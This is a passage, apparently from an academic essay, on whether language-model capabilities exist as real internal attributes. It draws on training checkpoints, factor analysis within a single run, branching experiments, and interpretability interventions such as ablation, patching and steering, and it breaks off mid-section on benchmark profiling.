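The reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write before it answers, is a harder case. This text becomes input for later steps, so a model may be able to complete a calculation it could not do in one step. Similarly, a person can multiply larger numbers with pen and paper. We might say that pen and paper change what the person can do, or that they let the person make better use of the same arithmetic ability.

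Comparisons between models don't establish how a larger reasoning budget affects a single model. Xu and colleagues found on four mathematics benchmarks that more capable models tended to write longer reasoning. But when Potatmitis and colleagues increased the reasoning effort, costs rose without a reliable gain in quality. The more capable models may write more because of how their developers trained them. If so, making a weaker model write more would not necessarily make it as capable.

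Li and Ni propose a rule for treating such conditions. If researchers name the condition when they report a result, as in "two-shot accuracy", each setting defines a separate quantity. If they don't, and the settings are interchangeable, they should average over them. By this rule, accuracy with a stated reasoning budget is a capability under that budget, whereas small changes in wording are noise. But if "capability" means something stored in the weights, prompts, languages and budgets can only change how it is expressed, because the weights stay the same.

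## Training checkpoints as repeated measurements of one model

Separate answers from a model with fixed weights don't covary, so they can't reveal a factor within it. During training, the weights change, and test scores change with them. A researcher who saves checkpoints during training can give each one the same tests. This produces many rounds of scores from one model, with real variation between rounds, like the data Borkenau and Ostendorf collected from each of their students.

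Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of open models for this kind of work. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints. A full training run takes 143,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after about two million tokens of text. All the sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can compare a small model with a large one that has seen exactly the same text.

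### One individual or a series of them

If an individual is one fixed set of weights, every checkpoint is a separate individual. A table of checkpoints then describes a small population of very closely related individuals, and any factor in it explains how they differ. Borsboom's objection applies in full, because each checkpoint's position on the factor is constant.

If the individual is the whole training run, its position on the factor varies, so that objection no longer applies. A claim about the factor could then be about what happens within one individual. But it would be about how the model learned, and even a complete account of how a model learned arithmetic over 143,000 steps might not explain how the final checkpoint adds two numbers.

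The argument for treating a training run as one individual is that each checkpoint comes from the last through many small changes. But a researcher can split a run by copying a checkpoint and continuing to train the two copies on different data. If this continuity were enough for identity, both copies would be the same individual as the original, and therefore as each other, even though they now answer differently. Philosophers have long discussed this problem for imaginary people who divide in two. Treating a run that never splits as one individual at different ages does little harm.

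Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia with nine additional seeds at each of five small sizes. They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all the answers match. On two sets of science questions, a model 7% of the way through training was about as similar to its own final version, judging by answers alone, as finished models of the same size with different seeds were to each other, with κ about 0.5 in both cases. Agreement with the final version rises after that and is much higher for late checkpoints.

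A network's internal workings can change even when its answers don't. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia checkpoints. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task, and they looked for the smallest one that kept at least 80% of that performance. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The circuit has roughly three steps. Some attention heads detect that John's name has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name.

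In the 160-million-parameter model, one of the copying heads began copying the name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept naming Mary. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the three steps remained important at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed. On this task, then, the algorithm stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed. A claim such as "this head copies the name" is therefore true of some checkpoints and false of others in the same run. The tasks were simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder ones might allow a wider range of algorithms.

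### P-technique

The factor analysis that Borkenau and Ostendorf ran on each student is called P-technique, and the psychologist Raymond Cattell developed it in the 1940s. The rows of the table are occasions in one person's life instead of different people, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The one-factor model becomes

E(X_tj | θ_t) = λ_j θ_t

where t is the occasion and j the test. The scores are now in standard deviations above or below the person's own average.

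To apply this to a language model, a researcher replaces the occasions with checkpoints and the tests with benchmarks. This also avoids a problem with leaderboards, where a model's position can fall because stronger models are released, just as John's position falls in Borsboom's example when everyone else becomes more intelligent. Here the checkpoints are compared only with others from the same run, so the release of stronger models has no effect.

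P-technique works best when the person fluctuates around a stable level, as moods often do. A model in training mostly gets better.

### The shared upward trend

Suppose a researcher tests five evenly spaced checkpoints on two benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | | |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | +15 | +5 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | +5 | +15 |
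| 4 | 55 | 45 | +15 | +5 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | +5 | +15 |

The scores correlate at 0.94, and a factor analysis of many benchmarks like these would find a strong general factor. But the changes correlate at −1, so when A gains a lot, B gains a little, and vice versa.

Both figures are correct. The 0.94 arises because both scores rise during training, which would also happen with two abilities that had nothing in common except that training improves them. Similarly, a child's height and vocabulary correlate strongly between the ages of two and ten because both increase with age. The −1 means that the stretches of training that help A most help B least.

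The −1 doesn't show that A and B compete inside the network either. The training text might have alternated between stretches heavy in mathematics, which A tests, and stretches heavy in fiction, which B tests. The pattern would then come from the order of the data, and a run with the same data in a different order might not show it.

### Removing the trend

The last two columns show the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, a method called differencing. Another option is to fit a straight line to each benchmark's scores and analyse the distances from it. In this example both lines rise by 10 points per checkpoint. The distances are −2, 3, −2, 3, −2 for A and 2, −3, 2, −3, 2 for B, and these also correlate at −1.

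The two methods agree here because the trend is a straight line, but learning curves usually flatten out. Suppose two benchmarks both go 20, 40, 50, 55, 55. The changes are 20, 10, 5 and 0 for both, and the distances from a fitted straight line are −7, 4.5, 6, 2.5 and −6 for both. The benchmarks therefore correlate perfectly under either method, because each method removes only a steady rise and leaves the shared slowdown in the data. A more flexible curve would help, but one that is too flexible can also remove the fluctuations the researcher wanted to study.

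Differencing also magnifies noise. If every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the error in each change has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, because it combines the errors of two scores. When a benchmark's true improvement between checkpoints is one point, most of the measured change is noise. This noise pulls the correlations between changes towards zero, which could hide a real factor.

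A more basic problem is that if a general ability grew steadily during training and raised every score, removing the trend would also remove that ability's effect. The same ambiguity arises in comparisons between models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) regresses each benchmark on models' release dates and repeats the factor analysis on the residuals. The fall in the first factor's share measures how much of the apparent general factor is associated with release date. It doesn't show whether later models share a stronger general ability or have improved at many separate things. Schmiedek and colleagues faced this problem with people, when removing the effects of practice also removed most of the general factor within their participants.

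Dynamic factor models, which Molenaar introduced to psychology in the 1980s, take a different approach. They describe how the latent variable moves from one occasion to the next. A simple version adds the equation

θ_t = φ θ_(t−1) + u_t

to the one-factor model. Here φ is the share of the previous position that carries over, and u_t is whatever new happens at occasion t. This suits checkpoints better than P-technique, which treats the rows as if their order didn't matter.

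The order of the checkpoints greatly affects how much evidence a run contains. Pythia has 143 evenly spaced checkpoints after the start of training. Suppose that, on each of two unrelated benchmarks, 95% of any departure from trend carries over to the next checkpoint on average. The correlation between the two sets of departures would then be about as uncertain as one computed from seven independent observations. Saving checkpoints more often would hardly help, because neighbouring ones would be even more alike.

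### When the structure changes during training

A standard dynamic factor model allows θ to change but keeps the loadings and φ fixed. This is a form of stationarity, and training seems to violate it. Some benchmarks are too hard for a model until late in the run. For the models of up to 410 million parameters that van der Wal and colleagues trained, four of the eight benchmarks stayed at chance level throughout, so their scores are almost entirely noise. If a larger model starts to score above chance on a benchmark halfway through training, that benchmark's loading would be about zero before that point and positive afterwards, so a single loading for the whole run would be wrong for both halves.

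The relationship between data and performance can also change during training. Biderman and colleagues compared how often terms had appeared in the training text of Pythia models with how well the models answered questions about them. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the two became correlated only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training.

Single items give a finer view than whole benchmarks. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed 16,239 multiple-choice items across the checkpoints of six models. The study sorted the items using eight other models that differed only in the year of the web pages they were trained on, from 2017 to 2024. Some items were about equally predictable to all eight models, while others were much more predictable to some models than to others. Su and colleagues interpret the items that varied as involving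 knowledge whose presence on the web changes from year to year.

At the earliest checkpoints, accuracy was about equal on the two groups of items. By the end of training, it was higher on the variable items in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Part of this gap was due to difficulty. The gap fell to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues accounted for how predictable each item was on average, and to 1.4 when they also accounted for how well the eight yearly models answered it. With only the first adjustment, the gap was 6.9 points on the benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and almost zero on the others.

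Items from the same benchmark can start with similar scores and then diverge, which a benchmark average would hide. Each of the six models had only one training run, and nobody changed the data, so the study only describes these runs. Showing that the variability of the web text caused some items to improve faster would require changing that variability and training again.

Van der Wal and colleagues allowed for changing structure by fitting a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states and moves between them. This is a latent variable model of a single run, but its latent variable is categorical, and the researchers fitted it to statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread, rather than to test scores. They chose five states, and most runs passed through them in order. Models of the same size changed states at similar training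 steps across seeds.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, left this path. Their weights began to look abnormal well before their test scores collapsed. The time each run spent in each state statistically explained 99% of the differences in final performance at that size. But with ten runs and four freely varying counts, chance alone would explain about 44% on average, and the two failed runs account for most of the differences. The prediction was also reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The states are useful for detecting failing runs, but they don't correspond to capabilities.

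### The same training with a different seed

A single run can't show which of its features come from the training procedure and which from chance. Pythia's fixed data order makes this worse, because if every model improved at step 50,000, the cause might be the text they had all just been trained on. The runs with extra seeds also shuffle the text differently, and van der Wal and colleagues found very similar learning curves in all but the two runs that failed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) similarly found that attention to the previous token develops on much the same schedule across these seeds.

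Some abilities emerge far less reliably across training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, runs with the same recipe fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, but a researcher who trained only one network per size would probably have seen a sudden jump in ability.

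Their grammar experiment resembles the two readings of John's 0.70. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct English one and a cruder one based on word order. They were then tested on sentences where a network following the English rule would score 100% and one following the crude rule would score 0%. Among 80 networks with three layers, scores clustered around 70%, and each network applied the rules inconsistently. Among networks with six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so their average score describes the population of seeds but almost no individual network.

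Training a larger language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from a trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 models from it by replacing its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and training it again. The training text was mostly news, with 10% from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Some of the models scored near 0% on MMLU, and others scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, or more. The models near 0% had failed to learn the required answer format, so the results are better evidence about learning a format than about learning the subject matter. The 80 runs also weren't independent, because the models started with most of their weights in common.

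Zhao and colleagues' results probably differ from van der Wal and colleagues' stable curves because the two studies used different tests. Zhao and colleagues looked at abilities that a network either acquires or doesn't, at model sizes where either outcome was possible. Their Qwen models' MMLU results split into two clusters, even though the models' general prediction error formed a single smooth one. For all-or-nothing abilities, a factor found in one run may not exist in the next run of the same recipe.

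### Branching from a checkpoint

All of these comparisons vary either time or the seed, and each of those changes many things at once. In a branching experiment, the researcher continues training from one checkpoint twice, changing only one thing between the two runs, and attributes later differences in behaviour to that change. The branches have identical histories up to the checkpoint, so this comes close to Holland's ideal of observing one unit both with and without a treatment.

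Biderman and colleagues tested how pronouns in the training data affect gender stereotyping in Pythia models. They resumed training from a checkpoint 7% before the end of a run, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones, and compared the result with the original run. At all four sizes they tried, the model trained on the altered text linked occupations to stereotypical pronouns less often. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one.

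This supports the individual-level claim that changing the pronouns late in training changed what these models learned and how they behaved, which is a much stronger claim than a correlation over checkpoints would allow. The comparison doesn't show which components changed. Ideally there would also be a third branch with an irrelevant change to the text, since even a trivial difference can make two runs diverge slightly. But the effect went in the same direction across four model sizes, so such divergence is an unlikely explanation here.

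Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, applied the method to capabilities. They took a partly trained checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, and trained several short branches from it. In each branch they replaced about 1% of the text with the correct answers to one benchmark, then tested the model on all the benchmarks. This produces a table of effects:

effect_ij = (score on i after training on the answers to j) − (score on i without them)

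Answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other effects between benchmarks were also substantial.

Such a table is laid out like a correlation matrix, but it need not be symmetric, because the effect of i's answers on j can differ from the effect of j's answers on i. The table also provides direct evidence about whether abilities improve one another during training, as mutualism requires. Leaderboard scores can't provide this evidence.

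With a little more work, researchers could use it to apply VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test for a general ability. If training on the answers to any one benchmark improved the other scores only through a single latent variable, the gains in those scores should be in the same proportions in every branch. Under mutualism, the proportions could differ between branches.

However, a simpler possible explanation for the 6.2 points is that the branch learned some shared facts or became used to the style, since ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain the same type of question in the same format. The experiment shows that training on one set of answers improved the score on the other set, but this could have happened without one ability improving another.

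Bordt and Pawelczyk also ran ten experiments within one full training run, altering 1.8% of the text in total. In one experiment, synthetic school mathematics problems made up 0.09% of the text. The resulting model solved such problems much better than the ordinary OLMo-2-1B, and did slightly better on problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. On 10,000 questions from other benchmarks, the two models were almost level, at 55.15% and 55.51%. Models on a leaderboard that are better at mathematics tend to be better at nearly everything else, but in this run mathematical ability improved more or less by itself.

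The conclusion depends on the ten experiments not interfering with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this with short branches, one for each experiment, and found no significant effect of any experiment on another's outcome.

### Suppressing an attention pattern during training

Changing the data does not show what happens inside the network. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead changed the internal development of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly start linking grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

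The sequence suggests that the pattern helps with grammar, but it is also what we would see if some third development produced both. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

total = prediction error + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses the pattern by penalizing it, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The grammar test presents pairs of sentences, so guessing scores 0.50.

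| Treatment of the pattern | Prediction error | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout lowered the grammar score by 7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. That seems too strong for the test as a whole, because the suppressed models still did far better than guessing, and with three seeds the 7-point drop is only about two standard errors. Promoting the pattern also didn't improve grammar.

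The penalty may have had other effects too, since the suppressed models became worse at predicting words in general, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might have acted through something closely tied to the pattern. The timing is more persuasive, because when they suppressed the pattern for a while and then stopped, it appeared earlier or later than usual, and the improvement in grammar still came after it. Briefly suppressing the pattern at the very start slightly lowered the prediction error, perhaps because the model had time to learn other things first, but this advantage faded with longer training.

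Chen and colleagues also compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seeds, and found that the strength of the pattern was unrelated to the models' grammar scores. Yet suppressing the pattern during training made grammar worse. These results can both be true if every normal run develops enough of the pattern that the remaining differences don't matter. The same problem arises with Borsboom's metre stick when all the rods are the same length. Comparing runs can therefore miss a cause that acts within every run, and a factor that explains the differences between runs may not act within any of them.

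The experiment supports the claim that having this pattern during training improves the finished model's grammar. But the model might use the pattern to learn grammar and later handle the same sentences in another way, much as the Pythia model went on naming Mary after one of its copying heads had stopped copying. To find out what a finished model uses, researchers have to switch off parts of it while it answers.

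## What an intervention inside one model establishes

Subject–verb agreement is a convenient case for such experiments. A model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the subject is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. The answer is easy to mark, and for years researchers have been altering the parts of language models that might produce it.

Before the program picks a token, the network gives every possible token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Agreement experiments often measure the margin between the two verbs:

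m = logit("are") − logit("is")

With a margin of 3, "are" is about 20 times as probable as "is". With a negative margin, the model prefers "is".

### Changing one activation

To intervene on an attention head, a researcher runs the prompt normally and records the margin. The researcher then reruns the prompt, but overwrites the head's activation h with a chosen value h′ when the computation reaches it. The later layers compute as usual from the resulting inputs. The difference between the two margins, both from the same model instance, is the effect of do(h = h′) on that prompt.

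In an ablation, h′ is a neutral value. It can be zero, the head's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on some unrelated prompt, which researchers call resampling. In patching, h′ comes from a prompt chosen for a particular contrast, such as "The key to the cabinet", where only the subject's number is different. In steering, the researcher keeps the original activation and adds a multiple of some direction v:

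h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found a good candidate for v. In the model it examined, one attention head writes the subject's grammatical number along a single direction, and later neurons respond to it by favouring singular or plural verbs. Adding enough of that direction should change the verb the model predicts, even though the prompt stays the same.

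Setting a component to zero can mislead about what it does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen model two-option questions about capital cities and chose 12 neurons with large effects on the answer. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But when Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The network depends on these neurons, but their activations are nearly the same for every question, so they can hardly carry information about a particular capital such as Paris.

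This is a reason to prefer values that occur naturally. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) gives each neuron the activation it would have had if the subject were swapped between singular and plural, whereas a neuron may never have an activation of zero on real text. The choice of value also affects results for attention heads. When *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) used swapped values in GPT-2, the effects of individual heads followed no consistent pattern across sentence structures. Zeroing gave clearer effects in the lower layers, but these may largely reflect the positions of important words rather than grammar.

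Patching results can be misleading too. Yavuz also asked three small models questions that need two steps, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer, Scar, depends on first identifying Simba. Yavuz then patched in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across the three models, this produced a preference for the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. However, activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's margin in a typical case. Part of the effect therefore came from damage to the right answer, which didn't require any information about Simba.

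### Average effects, necessity and sufficiency

One prompt could be a fluke, so researchers usually report an average over N prompts:

average effect = (1/N) Σ_i [m_i − m_i(do(h = h′))]

Here m_i is the normal margin on prompt i. An average drop of 2 might come from a drop of 4 on half of the prompts and no change on the rest. Inferring a drop of 2 on every prompt would be the fallacy of division again, with prompts in place of people.

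Patching can also go in two directions, which test different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, such as "The keys to the cabinet". The corrupt run uses a version without the relevant signal, such as "The key to the cabinet". The third run mixes the two. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt but gives one component its corrupt value, which shows whether the answer needs that component. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupt prompt but restores the component's clean value, which shows whether that component is enough to bring the answer back.

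Dividing each change by the whole gap between the clean and corrupt margins gives two scores:

necessity = (m_clean − m_noised) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

sufficiency = (m_denoised − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

A score of 1 means the one component moves the margin all the way, and 0 means it doesn't move the margin at all.

Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry the subject's number to the later layers. The margin is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupt one. The table shows head A's scores under three ways the later layers might combine the heads. Head B's scores would be the same.

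| How the heads combine | Clean prompt, A corrupted | Corrupt prompt, A restored | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either head is enough | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads are needed | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

If either head is enough, ablating one at a time will show no effect, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Corrupting both would lower the margin to −3. Other components can also compensate for an ablation by changing what they do, so a small effect may understate a component's normal role. If both heads are needed, denoising one at a time would miss them both.

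The table also shows why it can be meaningless to ask what share of an answer is due to one component. We can say each head contributes half when their effects are additive, but when both heads are needed, each has a necessity of 1, and the shares would sum to 200%.

Researchers can apply the same tests to a whole circuit. Makou and colleagues extracted subject-verb agreement circuits from five Pythia models, using sentences in which a noun closer to the verb differed in number from the subject. On average, the circuits alone kept 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model. When the researchers removed only the circuit's connections, accuracy fell below 1%. So the circuits were close to sufficient, and the models could hardly do the task without them. Guessing between "is" and "are" would give about 50% accuracy, so removing the connections did more than leave the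 models guessing.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Necessity and sufficiency scores come from interventions, but many claims about the internals of language models rest on weaker evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one.

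One associational question about agreement is whether some activations differ between singular and plural subjects. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the subject's number from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the number is decodable at that layer, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how research from 2016 to 2019 built a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and warn that its presence supports only limited conclusions.

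A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information about whether a review is positive is already in its words, and some of it survives a pass through a random network.

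Attention patterns are associational evidence too. Earlier work had found four heads in GPT-2 that consistently attend from a verb to its subject, so they look like the part of the model that finds subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this with an intervention. They gave the model fragments such as "The woman by the window is" and scored its preference between a continuation that suits the woman ("amused") and one that suits the window ("dusty"). A score of 1 means the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if the window were.

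GPT-2 normally scored 0.94. When the researchers forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the score fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. Redirecting these supposed subject heads didn't affect the score significantly more than redirecting random sets of four other heads, although it did have a significantly larger effect on a second measure based on all possible next words. The heads seem to have some influence, but much less than their attention patterns suggest. Timkey and Linzen think that other parts of the network may carry the same information. They also mention that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training, which may also be true of the attention pattern that Chen and colleagues suppressed in BERT.

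A counterfactual question concerns one particular answer, such as whether a model that wrote "are" would have written "is" if this head's activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider this harder to answer than an interventional question, because the researcher has to specify what would have stayed the same. They treat most counterfactual statements in the field as interventional results described in stronger language.

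For activations, that seems too strict, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the same weights and random numbers and change only the activation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network's own computation as the causal model. The caution applies fully to counterfactuals about anything more abstract. To find out whether the model would have written "is" if it had taken the subject to be singular, we first have to know which activations amount to taking the subject to be singular. "If this model had been worse at reasoning, it would have got this item wrong" is even harder to check, and has the same problem as the claim about a less intelligent Einstein.

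Joshi and colleagues also coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher rung than the method supported, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. Language models did most of the coding and agreed with one another only moderately, so these numbers are rough.

### Several explanations for the same results

An estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants to know, such as how far the margin falls, on average over these prompts, when head A gets its value from the singular version. Running the experiment gives that quantity. But the question "Which part of the network computes agreement?" may not have a unique answer. A question is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one answer, or only answers whose differences don't matter for the purpose. If a question isn't identifiable, more data of the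 same kind won't help, because the remaining answers all predict the same data.

The table row where either head is enough shows how this happens. Suppose the researcher keeps some heads, sets the others to the values they take for a singular subject, and checks whether the model still writes "are" after a plural subject. It does whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

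*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an example with this structure and shows that another intervention can identify the correct explanation. The researcher takes a singular prompt and sets only A to its plural value. The model switches to "are", which would not happen if B alone produced the answer. The same test on B rules out the explanation that A alone produces it. The remaining explanation is that either head is enough. The right test was easy to choose here because we knew how the heads were wired. In a large network, finding interventions that distinguish the candidate explanations is an open problem.

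Richer interventions don't always show which algorithm a network uses either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for each input being 1 alone. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out their intermediate steps. To test each match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

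Méloux and colleagues also searched for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85. Each had over 500 consistent interpretations on average. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, but fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. These are toy networks, and the researchers accept that language models might differ, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

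Some evidence suggests that it doesn't. In the two-step questions, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group had changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. A report that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer would therefore be true but arbitrary. Such alternatives were more common when the model's preference for its original answer had been weaker, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data.

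Two different circuits may implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues searched for agreement circuits using nouns that were rare, medium or common in the training text. The circuits differed between these groups about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the search with nouns of the same frequency. Connections that appeared in only one group's circuit helped almost as much with the other nouns. The search seems to pick somewhat arbitrarily among connections that do the same job, so counting circuits can overstate the number of rival explanations.

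Someone who only wants to change which verb the model uses can use any set of neurons that works. But a realist about capabilities is making a claim about what really produces the answer, and that claim has to exclude the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore calls identifiability the empirical precondition for realist claims.

### What the realist gains

Borsboom and colleagues objected that John's position on the latent variable never changes. An intervention inside a model avoids this problem because the head's activation takes different values in one model instance. The researcher imposes the difference, so no third factor can explain why the activation and the answer changed together. The outcome is the model's own answer, which doesn't depend on how other models perform. "This head's output helps to produce 'are' in this model" is therefore an individual-level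 causal claim supported by direct evidence.

The realist still can't say that the head's activation is the model's grammatical ability. The activation carries the subject's number, which changes from prompt to prompt, whereas the ability is supposed to be the same for all of them. Steering the activation towards "plural" would make the model get more plural sentences right and more singular ones wrong, which would change its behaviour without making it better or worse at agreement overall. The ability is more like how reliably the activation matches the subject's actual number. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that a steering direction can control a behaviour without being a variable that the model normally uses to produce it, and that the direction may mix several concepts.

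An intervention inside one model provides even less direct evidence about a latent variable. As with the attention pattern in BERT, an attention head could matter for grammatical agreement within every model on a leaderboard without explaining any of the differences between their scores.

Removing a component also doesn't set the model to a lower level of the capability. Suppose model A gets 95% on an agreement test and 80% on arithmetic, and models one standard deviation below it on the general factor typically get 85% and 65%. Ablating the head that carries the subject's number might leave model A with 50% and 80%. Its average has fallen, but only because of the agreement test, whereas weaker models typically do worse on both. Model A is therefore not exchangeable with the models at its new level.

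Models with equal scores may not be interchangeable in this sense even before anyone alters them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one, so there is no reason to expect the same ablation to do equal damage in all of them.

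### Is the causal account too demanding?

Freiesleben, who finds the known mechanisms too narrow, would take these gaps to confirm that the realist account requires too much. On this argument, the realist must supply especially strong evidence to infer an internal attribute from behaviour. Researchers would need robust links between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour that we call reasoning, and a complete explanation of how Pythia chooses between "is" and "are" would fall far short of that.

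Freiesleben considers two fallback positions for the realist. The first is to accept that nobody can measure such an attribute if it doesn't exist, and to stop attributing capabilities to language models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do, whether or not it names anything inside them. The second is to say that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so the realist would be left with a network of associations, which is close to what Freiesleben proposes.

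A better reply for the realist is that the causal account gives a condition for validity, which a test can meet before anyone has proved that it does. Thermometers measured temperature long before physicists could explain heat. Without a known mechanism for reasoning, the validity of reasoning benchmarks is unproven, but the account can still apply to them. Freiesleben could answer that researchers need guidance now, and that a condition nobody can check offers little. That is a fair reason to use another framework in the meantime, but it doesn't show that the realist is wrong about what validity is.

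Realists can also start with something smaller than reasoning. Agreement is a narrow ability, but it is more general than a fact about Paris because it applies to almost any noun. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found with some nouns mostly worked for others. The causal account is demanding but not hopeless for a test of agreement. What we call reasoning might consist of many such narrow abilities with no common source. In that case, a reasoning benchmark would not be a valid measure of one attribute, and realists should be willing to accept that result.

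On this account, a capability could also be a property of thousands of components together rather than have a single location. But the more widely it is spread, the harder it is to identify, because more combinations of components will fit the same experimental results.

Freiesleben is therefore right about reasoning for now, but too pessimistic about narrower abilities. Each intervention described here changed only one kind of answer. To find evidence for a broad capability, researchers would have to alter a component and see performance change across many different tests, while abilities that don't depend on it stay intact.

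## Experiments that disable parts of a model and rescore it on tests

To look for a broad capability, researchers can disable one set of components at a time and rescore the model on many tests. Several recent studies have produced tables of such results, with a row for each ablation and a column for each test. How to interpret these tables depends heavily on how the researchers chose the components, what they replaced them with and what they compared the damage to.

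### Ten sets of weights and ten benchmarks

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. The researchers took ten abilities from research on human intelligence, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had an OpenAI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers shown a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

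For each set of questions, they then scored the weights of a small Llama model by importance:

importance of weight w = |w × ∂L/∂w|

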